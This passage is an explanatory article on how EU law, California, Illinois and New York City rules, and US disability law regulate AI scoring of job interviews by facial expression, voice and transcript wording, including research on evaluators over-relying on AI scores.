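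Lakhiwal and colleagues also found that evaluators who could see the AI scores relied on them and discounted their own judgement. This weakens human review, because the AI scores did not distinguish honest candidates from deceptive ones, whereas people who watched the videos generally gave exaggerators lower ratings, according to Melancon. An employer that wants an independent human opinion should probably ask recruiters to record their own score before they see the software's.

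### Which kinds of scoring does the law cover?

The table shows which kinds of scoring each law covers. Except for the EU ban, covering a practice means regulating it, not prohibiting it.

| Law | Smiles and other expressions | Voice and fluency | Wording of a transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on inferring emotions | If the software infers an emotion | If the software infers an emotion | No |
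| EU duties for high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California's 2025 regulations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois video interview law | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the answer was on video |
| US disability law | If it disadvantages disabled people | If it disadvantages disabled people | If it disadvantages disabled people |

### The European Union

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, published that month, interpret "workplace" to include recruitment, so the ban protects candidates as well as employees. It covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, but not software that analyses only the text of an answer.

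The Act distinguishes between detecting an expression and inferring an emotion. Software may detect that a candidate is smiling or speaking loudly, but may not infer from this that the candidate is happy or angry. Similarly, an employer could time pauses to assess fluency but not to infer fear.

The ban might not cover a system like the MIT model, which used the amount of smiling directly to predict a hireability rating, without first estimating an emotion. The smile would still affect the candidate's chances just as much. A score for "positive emotion" based on facial movements would be harder to defend, even though Singhania and colleagues say they measure outward behaviour, not inner feelings. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, so the exact boundary is uncertain.

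The AI Act also classifies systems that evaluate job candidates as high-risk, whether they analyse faces, voices or words. Developers will have to examine their training data for bias, document how their systems work and design them so that people can oversee them. Employers will have to assign competent people to that oversight and tell candidates that such a system is in use. Overseers must also be made aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, the problem Lakhiwal's team found.

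These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Until then, candidates rely mainly on the ban, discrimination law and the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts important decisions made solely by automated means.

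### California, Illinois and New York City

California's Civil Rights Council adopted regulations on automated decisions in employment that took effect on October 1, 2025. The regulations explicitly cover software that analyses facial expressions, word choice or voice in online interviews, and so apply to software that measures smiles, prosody or fluency. They also state that analysing an applicant's tone of voice or facial expressions may discriminate by race, national origin, sex or disability.

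The regulations do not ban such analysis, but they make it unlawful to use a system that discriminates, including through a proxy. They define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one, so vocal pitch could be a proxy for sex. Courts may consider whether an employer tested its system for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. This gives employers a reason to run tests like those of Booth and colleagues before using a system.

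The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020, applies when an employer uses AI to analyse videos that applicants record. The employer must tell applicants about the AI beforehand, explain how it works and what general types of characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent. The act treats smiles, voices and words alike, but it does not cover audio-only interviews. It sets no standard of accuracy, so an employer could lawfully score smiles under the act after explaining that it does so. The required explanation resembles the one that reduced exaggeration in Lakhiwal's experiment.

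Since January 1, 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has also prohibited employers from using AI in hiring in a way that has a discriminatory effect. The ban applies to AI used in any kind of interview, including audio-only interviews.

New York City requires regular bias audits of some automated hiring tools. HireVue tells its customers that they must have a current audit, publish the results and give candidates ten days' notice. The city's rules require the audit to compare selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by disability, so a system could pass while giving low scores to people who stutter.

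### US disability law

The Americans with Disabilities Act applies to employers with at least 15 employees. It does not mention AI, but it covers any selection criterion that screens out, or tends to screen out, people with disabilities. An employer may use such a criterion only if it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. A score for smiling, eye contact, tone of voice or fluency could be unlawful if it excludes an autistic candidate or one who stutters and the employer cannot show that the job requires what the score measures.

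Another provision requires employers to choose and administer tests so that the results reflect the skill being tested, not an applicant's impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills, unless the test is meant to measure those skills. If an employer uses an interview to assess problem solving, a stutter should not lower the score. If the job consists of giving spoken instructions in emergencies, the employer has a stronger case for assessing speech itself.

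In 2022, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the act, published guidance with a similar example. It warned that software inferring problem-solving ability from speech patterns is unlikely to score someone with a speech impediment fairly. The agency removed the guidance from its website in January 2025, but this did not change the law.

The act protects individuals as well as groups, so a rejected candidate does not need statistics like those behind the four-fifths rule. This matters because employers seldom know enough about applicants' disabilities to calculate such statistics. The candidate still has to find out that the software caused the rejection, which is one of the difficulties in the Intuit complaint.

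Employers must also provide reasonable accommodations, such as accurate captions or another form of assessment. HireVue lets candidates opt out of AI scoring and have a recruiter score their answers with the same rubric. This keeps transcription errors from affecting the score, but a candidate who stutters is then judged by someone who can hear the stutter. Having the recruiter read a corrected transcript instead would avoid both problems.
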